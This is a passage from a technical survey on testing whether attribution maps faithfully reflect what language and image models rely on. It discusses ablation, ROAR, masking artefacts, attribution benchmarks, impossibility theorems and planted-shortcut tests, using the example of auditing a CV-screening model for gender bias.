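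An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent on clean images to 0.5 percent when 90 percent of the pixels were replaced at random, but models trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore happened because the altered images were unfamiliar to the classifier, not because information was missing. Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Removing features without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

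If accuracy does not fall after retraining, either the removed features were uninformative or other features carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to show that the review is positive. The paper's version for text, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, and uses a new map from the retrained model to choose the next tenth. If the new map is good, "liked" should get a high score and be masked too. On a dataset of long, repetitive medical records, gradient maps beat random masking only with this recursive procedure.

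They scored each map as a percentage of the largest possible advantage over random masking. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 57 percent for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and −14 percent for an older kind of network. On another task it scored −28 percent for RoBERTa, although with a very wide margin of error. They concluded that nobody can recommend one attribution method for all models and tasks.

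ROAR has biases of its own. Because the maps in Recursive ROAR explain the correct answer, the masking can reveal that answer. If the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews, a review in which "bad" is still visible is probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this. The researchers argue that such leaks can make a map look worse than it is but not better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR more generally has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

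For an auditor, the bigger problem is that ROAR evaluates retrained models rather than the one in use. If a company retrained its screening model without pronouns, the new model might learn to rely on first names even if the old one didn't. Recursive ROAR would then identify the names as a cue, but only for the new model. Retraining also has to be repeated for every map and every fraction removed, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. ROAR is useful for comparing attribution methods in research, but it can't establish what a deployed model relies on.

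### Text unlike anything the model has seen

Most ablation tests that don't retrain the model give it out-of-distribution inputs, such as a CV full of mask tokens. Hooker and colleagues objected that you then can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues partly disagree. They write that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

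Their own objection is that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on unfamiliar text the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random starting weights. They imagine a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which the model never saw in that training. Suppose the model gives "terrible" a 0.05 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask token 0.50. The word's effect is then −0.45. A second training run with different starting weights might give the mask token 0.90, making the effect −0.85, although both models learned the same thing about "terrible".

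How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the model's output changes when we blank out "she", then observing a change is enough to support it, however odd the blanked text is. The claim that the model learned to count "she" against applicants needs more support, because the blank itself may have caused much of the change.

One remedy is to train the model on ablated text so that it becomes familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed at random. Averaged over six datasets, this lowered BERT's accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points and raised its accuracy on ablated text by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's maps from 0.52 to 0.36 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar text makes it easier to find words whose removal pushes the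 model's confidence to an extreme.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch and left the other half unmasked. Trained this way, RoBERTa performed no worse on unmasked text across 16 datasets, although it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. They then compared the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts, to test statistically whether the masked inputs were still unfamiliar to the model. This test can detect a problem but can't prove that there is none. The approach also starts from models whose original training included mask tokens, which is not true of most text-generating models.

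The difference matters a lot for general-purpose models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* compares two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One was fine-tuned on movie reviews, and the other was only trained to follow instructions. The study counts a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigns it a lower probability than it assigns to 99 percent of the original reviews. Masking the words that a gradient map scored highest pushed none of the texts past this threshold for the fine-tuned version, but 94.8 percent for the instruction-following one. Erasing the words instead lowered the second figure to 19.9 percent.

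The same study replaces the words with fluent text from a second language model, the editor. With the best of three editors, only 1.4 percent of the texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model. But someone has to train the editor, and it adds new content. Its task in the study is to reverse the model's answer, so it can turn "a dull film" into "a superb film". The answer then changes partly because of "superb", so the change is weak evidence of how much the model relied on "dull".

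*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests which remove or mask input are unreliable for large language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text looks unnatural. Replacing the removed text with synthetic text doesn't entirely solve this, since the new text may contain patterns that the model can exploit, such as its own writing style. For instance, a model that screens CVs could raise an applicant's score because the edited CV reads more like the model's own writing.

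Someone could also exploit the difference between normal and ablated text on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds to existing classifiers an algorithm that raises their ablation test results without changing their task performance. On questions about medical trials, the comprehensiveness of a random map rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A company that knew which tests an auditor would run could presumably do something similar.

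Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the objection into their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given family of interventions and a given tolerance if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

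Agreement requires |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the observed change in a logit, Δℓ̂ is the change that the map predicts and ξ is the tolerance. If a map predicts that masking "she" will lower the logit for a rejection by 0.31, and the logit falls by 0.25, the difference of 0.06 is within a tolerance of 0.10. If the model was trained without masks, the map still doesn't count as faithful under this definition, because the test is invalid.

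Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masks because it was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens. A model must be trained this way from the start, but the drawback may be modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. An auditor of an existing commercial model can't change how it was trained, and often can't find out what the training included.

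Faithfulness in this sense is always relative to particular interventions. Steerling-8B's input scores are the effects of masking one token, so they automatically agree with tests that mask one token. They may not predict the effect of masking five tokens or swapping "she" for "he". For ordinary models, a swap is more likely than masking to be a valid test, because they were trained on many sentences with either pronoun.

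### Redundant cues

Deleting one cue at a time can miss a model's reliance on redundant cues, such as a male name and "he" in the same CV, because the remaining cue gives the same information. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", which remains clearly positive if any one of its adjectives is deleted.

The remedy is to remove the cues together. With a list of gender markers, this takes only one more run with all of them removed. Without a list, it helps to recompute the map after every removal, since a second cue often gains importance once the first is gone. However, this multiplies the compute needed for the map by the number of steps.

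Zhou and Shah search directly for a good order in which to remove tokens. At each step, they keep the 100 most promising partial rankings and extend each with every remaining token in turn. On movie-review sentences averaging 19 words, the resulting rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for LIME. The search evaluates up to about 19,000 partial rankings for a 19-word sentence, but up to about 18 million for a 600-token CV.

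Removing the markers together also makes the text more unusual, which brings back the out-of-distribution problem. A CV with no name, pronouns or honorific may look like an incomplete form. Swapping all the markers at once, where counterparts exist, avoids most of this problem and also prevents contradictions, such as a male name followed by "she".

### The choice of replacement

An ablation test can remove a word in at least five ways. Hase and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced them with a mask token, set their embeddings to zero, hid them from the model's attention, or averaged the model's predictions over likely substitutes. They removed the same random tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of removal. Using mask tokens and hiding tokens from attention lowered the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa the least. Zero embeddings gave accuracy up to 10 points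 lower than mask tokens on movie reviews, and averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points below the best method. Training the models on ablated text eliminated nearly all of these differences.

The choice of replacement can also change which map scores best. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* reports that the ranking of attribution methods stayed consistent across its three editors but differed significantly with erasure, masks and other simple replacements. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement used.

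An auditor can test a single word by trying several replacements and reporting the range of scores. Suppose a CV with "he" scores 0.60, and the score becomes 0.59 with "they", 0.58 with "the applicant", 0.45 when the word is deleted and 0.40 with a mask token. The two natural replacements barely change the score, so the larger drops probably come from the damage to the sentence. If all four had lowered the score by about 0.15, the evidence that the model relies on "he" would be much stronger.

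Each replacement adds a run per text, which is practical for a few words but not for every token in the vocabulary. The exact formula for the averaged score of Shilpika and colleagues has one term per token, usually tens of thousands in all. Averaging can also hide disagreement among replacements that an auditor would want to see.

### Checking ablations with ablations

An occlusion map scores each token by the effect of deleting it, so checking the map by deleting single tokens repeats the same experiment. Zhou and Shah prove that no map can beat occlusion on two common tests. One checks whether deleting the top-scored token reverses the model's decision. The other computes the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of single deletions, which is 1 for occlusion.

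Occlusion's perfect correlation with single-word deletion is fine if the question is what happens when one word is removed. It becomes a problem when it is presented as independent evidence that the map is right, or used to rank occlusion above other methods. Tests that remove several tokens are only partly circular. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.51, below LIME at 0.68 and Shapley values at 0.61. LIME isn't independent of deletion tests either, since it learns its scores from random deletions.

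Similar caution applies to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's finding that occlusion maps were consistently the most faithful for their specially trained models. They attribute this to the models' ability to handle masks, which is plausible, but their test masks tokens, as occlusion does. To reduce this overlap, an auditor can use different changes to make and test a map, for example masking words to make it and swapping them to test it. This takes extra runs, and a disagreement is harder to interpret because the map may be right for masks and wrong only for swaps.

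### Comparing with random tokens

Removing almost anything from a text changes the model's output a little, so a drop means little without a baseline. On a fact-checking task, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention maps had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, while random scores had 0.034. In Zhou and Shah's experiments on movie reviews, random scores reached 0.218. A comprehensiveness of 0.2 would be well above random on the fact-checking task but slightly below it on the movie reviews, even allowing for the different fractions of removed text that the two studies averaged over.

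Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore report the logarithm of the ratio between a map's result and the result for random scores, so a value below zero is worse than random. When six language models with up to 9 billion parameters completed factual sentences, maps from the last layer's attention averaged −0.04 and maps from attention rollout averaged −0.03. Hooker and colleagues also used a second control, a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the model. A map that does no better than this filter may only be showing features of the image.

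For a claim about one word, random tokens are a weak control, because many of the tokens in a CV are commas, dates and words like "of", and deleting them rarely matters. A fairer control has the same number of tokens and the same type. If the auditor removes a three-token first name, the control should be another three-token name, such as that of a former employer. If the auditor removes a pronoun that is the subject of a sentence, the control should be the subject of another sentence.

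Suppose deleting "she" changes a score by 0.04. The auditor then deletes 199 comparable pronouns, some of them from other CVs because one CV doesn't have enough, and 29 of these deletions change the score by at least 0.04. The usual estimate of how often chance would produce an effect this large is (29 + 1) / (199 + 1), or 15 percent, so the test gives little reason to think that "she" affects the score more than other pronouns do. The test needs at most 199 extra pairs of runs, and the auditor can reuse these controls to test other pronouns.

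Swaps need a control too. If replacing "Emily" with "James" raises a score by 0.05, the auditor should also replace "Emily" with "Laura" and "James" with "Robert". If these same-gender swaps change the score by 0.05 about as often as cross-gender swaps do, the model is sensitive to names, but the test has not shown that the model is sensitive to gender.

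## How well do maps predict ablation results, and can any method guarantee it?

Early comparisons of maps with ablation results mostly tested attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, and then by how much the output changed when they left each word out. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.05 for some newsgroup posts to 0.44 for some hospital records. It was about 0.30 for film reviews, which means that for any two words in a review, the one with more attention also affected the output more about 65 percent of the time. Gradients agreed with the leave-one-out scores better than attention did, with τ higher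 by more than 0.2 on average. Attention also agreed better in a simpler network that processes each word separately, probably because each position in a recurrent network also holds information from neighbouring words.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights with very different ones and often got nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this test separates the weights from the rest of the model, which was trained with them. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. In one experiment, they passed a trained network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes one word at a time. In identifying diabetes patients, the simpler network scored 0.753 out of 1 with these weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The weights therefore contained information about which words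 are useful for the task, but they may not predict the effect of removing a word. On that question, Wiegreffe and Pinter called Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing.

Other attribution methods also often disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often differed in the top features, their order and their signs. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements. In a separate study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting maps, and in 86 percent of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. If two maps rank the same words in different orders, at most one can match the order found by a given ablation test.

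### Recent comparisons on language models

Attention weights can predict ablation results quite well if a method learns which heads to trust, as AT2 does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with a plain average over all heads, with the gradient norm, and with a method much like LIME that fits a new linear formula to each text using 32 to 256 ablations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising news and answering questions from documents, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They used two measures:

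- The top-5 drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the five top-scored tokens or sentences.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a map predicts the effects of random removals. For each removal, one adds up the scores of the tokens that remain and records the actual probability of the response. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so 1 is perfect.

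AT2 consistently beat the gradient norm and the plain average. It performed about as well as the LIME-like method, which needs at least 32 extra runs for every text. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general set of instructions as when learned from the task itself. The plain average did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. The same group had previously found that averaging worked well for some models and was very inaccurate for others, so an auditor can't trust it on a model where it hasn't been tested.

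This is good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing text. But AT2 learns to predict the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well a map does this, so the test is close to the training. The result doesn't show that AT2 would predict the effect of swapping "he" for "she".

A map with a high LDS can also be badly wrong about single words. In the earlier example of the CV with a male name and "he", a map might score each cue 0.5. If each cue has a 50 percent chance of being removed, this map has an LDS of 0.82 for the either-cue model and for the both-cues model. But deleting "he" alone changes the output of only the both-cues model.

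Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their own method, LTP, starts from the direction in the model's internal activity that raises the answer's logit and traces it back through the layers to the input in a single backward pass. To test a map, they replaced the top-scored tokens with zero embeddings and measured what percentage of the correct answer's probability remained. They then repeated the measurement with only those tokens kept and the rest replaced. The table gives the second percentage minus the first, averaged over different numbers of top-scored tokens, so higher is better.

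| Method | Known 1000 (completing facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (finding answers in a passage) | IMDb (judging film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, plain average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
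| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

On SQuAD, where the answer is usually in one short stretch of the passage, several methods did well, and the plain average of attention nearly matched LTP. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, every method except LTP scored below 12. Removing the words that the best of these other methods ranked highest left 79.7 percent of the probability on average, compared with 84.4 percent for random words.

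Scores on IMDb are low partly because of the task. A scathing review remains scathing without a few of its words, so even a perfect ranking couldn't reach the scores possible on SQuAD. But LTP scored 30.2, so the other methods still fell well short of what was achievable. A CV is probably more like a film review than a SQuAD passage, because names, pronouns, clubs and colleges can all indicate gender. The IMDb column is therefore likely to be more relevant for an audit.

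The comparison also depends on replacing word embeddings with zeros, which Jantsch and colleagues concede may produce out-of-distribution inputs. They chose this replacement to keep their results comparable with earlier work. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, it was one of the more damaging ways to remove a word, so some of the differences between methods could reflect which words the model handles worst when their embeddings are zero.

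Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tried to fix the problem that a gradient can be zero for a word that matters. Their score for token i is

HETAᵢ = Mᵢ × (0.5Sᵢ + 0.5Iᵢ),

where Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the output, Sᵢ measures curvature (how fast the gradient itself changes as the token's embedding changes), and Iᵢ measures how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both scaled so that higher is better. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset of related words separated by distracting sentences, HETA had a soft comprehensiveness of 10.3, and the best of nine rivals had 2.05. With Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 9.9 and 1.55.

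There are two reasons to be cautious about these very large margins. First, Iᵢ is itself the result of an ablation, so HETA has already used something close to the test. Second, some of the published numbers look wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, four of the nine rival methods each have the same soft comprehensiveness score on all three datasets (−1.48 for attention rollout, for example), which is very unlikely if each number was measured separately. Scores on another measure go up to 5.10, although its definition limits them to 1.

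HETA's formula also fails to handle redundant cues. In the either-cue model, changing or masking one cue has no effect while the other is present, so Sᵢ and Iᵢ are both zero. HETA therefore gives zero to both the name and "he", as occlusion and the gradient do.

### Why the winner changes

AT2, LTP and HETA each did best, or tied for best, in a comparison run by the people who proposed it, which is typical of the field. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 faithfulness tests, one for each combination of five underlying maps, two metrics, two models and two datasets, with an average improvement of 11 percent. Such results can be correct, but the people who propose a method also choose the datasets, the way of removing words and the settings for rival methods. An auditor choosing a method would learn more from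 a comparison by people who had not invented any of the candidates.

Some comparisons of attribution methods don't use ablation. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) find that their method far outperforms integrated gradients and SHAP on three fine-tuned language models. However, they judged correctness against GPT-4.1's ranking of which words were most important for the correct label. Two people ranked the words in a sample of the texts and largely agreed with GPT-4.1. Their agreement supports the ranking as a description of what readers consider important, so the experiment tests plausibility.

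Even among ablation tests, the ranking of methods depends on the metric and the dataset. In Pramanik and colleagues' results for GPT-J on questions about stories, TDD-backward ranked first among the nine rival methods on soft comprehensiveness but sixth on soft sufficiency. Attention rollout ranked eighth on soft comprehensiveness for the stories but first for biographies.

When the output is a long text, researchers also have to choose how to measure whether it has changed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests sentence scores by prompting the model with only the top-scored sentences and comparing the new text with the original. One comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are when represented as lists of numbers, and another used a classifier to predict whether the new text implies the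 original sentence. Methods based on matching words looked better under cosine similarity because the sentences they selected shared many words with the output. The models could also write plausible biographies from memory, which limited the effect of removing any sentence.

The size of the removed unit also matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares ablation results across language models answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one. The median agreement between models was 0.451 for deleting whole sentences and 0.168 for deleting single words. For sentences, the models agreed fairly well on how strongly a deletion changed their internal activity, but much less on whether the change pushed the answer towards yes or no. An auditor who can't run ablations on a company's model therefore learns little about its reliance on "she"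 from ablating an open one. A map that predicts ablations well on the open model may also do worse on the closed one.

### What no complete and linear map can guarantee

Better methods may well improve these results. But for a large family of maps, there is a proof that no method can guarantee correct conclusions about how a model would behave on a changed input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, make three assumptions:

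- The map is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, or the average output if there are several baselines.
- The map is linear. If a model is a sum of simpler functions, its map is the sum of their maps.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It includes models that behave one way near the input in question and another way elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

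Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since both methods have both properties.)

The theorem is about any rule for drawing a conclusion from a map, such as "if the score for 'he' is above 0.1, the model treats 'he' and 'she' differently". The rule may involve some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it detects the behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it clears any model that doesn't. The theorem states that

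sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

In the worst case, reading the map is no better than guessing. Without looking at the map, tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always concluding that the model has the behaviour achieves 1 + 0 = 1.

The proof works by finding models that have the same map but behave differently. Suppose two screening models add up separate contributions from each part of a CV, and differ only in how they treat the pronoun:

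| Pronoun | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blank | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "she" | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Because the map is linear, we can consider the pronoun's contribution separately from the rest of the CV. With a blank as the baseline, completeness requires "he" to get 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 in both models. The rest of the CV is the same, so the two maps are identical. But replacing "he" with "she" changes nothing in model A and lowers the score by 0.30 in model B. If a rule for reading this map outputs "the model treats the pronouns differently" with probability p, it is right about model B with probability p and right about model A with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1 for any rule.

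The same construction works for any score. The score of "he" depends on the pronoun's contribution at only two points, "he" and the blank. A model builder can therefore choose how the model treats "she" and then adjust how it treats the blank until "he" has a score of zero, 0.15 or −0.15. For features that take continuous values, such as years of experience, functions made of straight-line pieces are enough, and ordinary neural networks can compute them.

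### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to very small changes. If a model is smooth, its gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in an input. This is useful for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but the word "he" in a CV has no slightly different version. In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues likewise object that the local sensitivity a gradient measures doesn't match the size of the changes people want to know about.

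Restricting the class of models can also restore the guarantee. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. Dividing the score by that difference gives the weight, which predicts the effect of any change to the feature. Large language models are far more complex, but developers may be able to train them so that particular maps predict the effects of particular interventions.

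An auditor can avoid the problem in the example by using the female version of the CV as the baseline, since the scores then add up to the effect of swapping the two versions. The guarantee covers only this total, so if the versions differ in several words that interact, the score for one word can still differ from the effect of swapping that word alone. The auditor can also find the total without a map, by running the model on both versions.

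The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. Occlusion, for example, isn't complete. It always correctly predicts the effect of deleting a single word, but not always the effect of other changes. The theorem doesn't cover attention weights or AT2 either, but falling outside it doesn't guarantee that a method's predictions are correct.

Caraker and colleagues proved that if several features carry overlapping information, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model correctly, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature. Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, verified theirs. Most of their experiments used tables of data rather than text, and rankings were unstable in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Rankings can change even when the maps are accurate, because one training run may produce a model that uses the applicant's first name and another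 a model that uses the pronouns. A faithful map and the result of an ablation test should then both change. Averaging the maps of many retrained models makes the ranking more stable, but an audit usually concerns the one model that the company uses.

### How much a worst-case result matters in practice

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that any rule for reading these maps will fail on some models, but it doesn't show that trained language models are usually among them. In Jantsch and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients scored 61.6 on SQuAD, against 1.8 for random scores, so its maps clearly contained useful information about which words mattered. Its advantage was much smaller on film reviews, where it scored 11.1 against 1.5.

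However, the bad cases can also occur in ordinary models. Integrated gradients gives identical maps for the either-cue and both-cues models, which are about as simple as models can be. In language models, its scores also depend on how the model responds to mixtures of a blank and a real word, which training does little to shape directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tables and images, where these methods often did little better than guessing. For language models, the closest evidence comes from comparisons like Jantsch and colleagues', which mostly remove groups of top-scored words. These comparisons don't measure how often a high score for one pronoun correctly predicts the effect of swapping it. That success rate is probably well above chance for some models and tasks and close to chance for others, and an auditor can't tell which from the map alone.

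An auditor can find out by running swaps on a few hundred CVs and checking whether the scores predicted the results. If they did, the auditor could reasonably use the maps to choose which remaining CVs to examine first. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the auditor now has evidence about the particular model as well as the map.

When the question is about a known pair of words, it is usually simpler to swap them and rerun the model than to use a map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* points out that once the task is defined concretely, repeatedly running the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Testing one pronoun swap on 1,000 CVs takes 2,000 forward runs. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes on the same CVs, and with a blank baseline it still wouldn't determine what happens when "he"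 becomes "she".

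## Do maps find a feature when the right answer is known in advance?

An attribution method is easier to judge when the researcher already knows what the model relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using a BERT classifier and a sentence from a film review. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names couldn't have told from these maps whether it did.

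### How a known-answer test works

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that stamps the date on its X-rays and a general hospital that doesn't. Cancer is more common at the centre, so a model could learn to predict it from the stamp. But if the model learned the medical signs instead and ignored the stamp, a map that highlighted the stamp would be wrong.

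To remove this doubt, they first make all the other evidence less useful by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then add a watermark to the images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark can't expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 the limit is 50 percent, so a model that gets 95 percent of the test images right must be using the watermark. One could do the same with CVs by assigning "interview" and "reject" at random, then writing "he" in every CV marked "interview" and "she" in the rest.

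A correct map should give nearly all of its score to the planted feature F. If sᵢ is the score of feature i, the share is

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|.

F has to include every place where the watermark could have been. A model may predict "no cancer" because the corner of the image is blank, and a map that highlights the blank corner is right in that case. The reverse test uses a feature with no relation to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. The border doesn't help an accurate model predict the label, so the map should not highlight it.

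This design avoids several weaknesses of ablation. The planted cue is in the training data and the test inputs are left intact, so they aren't out-of-distribution. When the labels are random, nothing else in the input can substitute for the cue. The right answer also doesn't come from deleting words one at a time, a method that would favour occlusion. Sarpong and Commey add that planted cues, unlike human annotations of important words, reveal what a model relies on.

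Researchers who plant a cue have to assume that the model uses only that cue, which may not be true. In an earlier test, researchers used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and treated the background as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures did well with either the background or the animal alone. Researchers also have to assume that a method that finds an artificial cue in a specially trained model would find a natural cue in the model under audit.

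### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in film reviews and Wikipedia comments:

- **Single token.** One invented token decides the label.
- **Token in context.** The invented token decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two invented tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on a mixture of original and altered texts. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, these models got at least 99.7 percent right, while models trained on the original texts alone got 50 percent. They scored each map by precision, the share of its top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table shows results for film reviews averaging roughly 200 tokens.

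| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
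| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Several methods almost always ranked a single planted token first. With two planted tokens, a precision of about 0.5 often means the method found one and missed the other. On the Wikipedia comments, the gradient norm on the LSTM required reading down to about the 26th-ranked token, on average, to find both parts of the context shortcut.

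Small choices in how the maps were computed greatly affected their precision. For BERT, averaging the gradient over the embedding dimensions instead of taking the L2 norm lowered precision on the single token from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another study found planted tokens only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from mask to padding tokens lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.28. But on short reviews the padding baseline did slightly better (0.79 against 0.71), so there is no simple rule for choosing a baseline.

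The gradient norm did best for BERT, but it can miss redundant cues completely, and these shortcuts included none. The label depended on one token or on two tokens together, never on two tokens that were each enough alone. CVs often contain redundant cues, so the BERT result is less encouraging for an audit than it looks.

### Features that the model must use

Zhou and colleagues planted a cue made of ordinary words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention got more than 97 percent right, so it must have been using the articles. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words but received only 8.6 percent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent.

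In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. On average, those articles received 12.0 percent of the attention, and the useless ones in the first half received 12.6 percent. This may be partly because, in a recurrent network, attention to "beer" in "the beer" can also pass on information about "the". The attention could then be working properly, but the map would still mislead a reader.

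They also trained 100 image models to distinguish similar birds, each on images with one of five planted alterations, such as a watermark or a change in brightness. SHAP did best, but on average it gave only 69 percent of its score to the altered regions, which covered 40 percent of the image. For models that had to rely almost entirely on those regions, the share should have been close to 100 percent.

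Real features usually compete with other useful information, which this design can imitate by choosing r above 0.5. Suppose r = 0.8 and the model is nearly perfect. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the watermark and at most 0.8 with the rest of the image. Taking 0.8, the Shapley values are

watermark: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35,

rest of the image: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15.

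The watermark should therefore get at least 0.35/0.50, or 70 percent, of the score. SHAP's score for watermarks clearly fell as r increased, as it should. Its scores for the other four alterations didn't follow this pattern, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests knew which cue to look for, but auditors often don't and hope that a map will reveal it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps can reveal unknown cues that image models rely on. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. In each task, the researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class.

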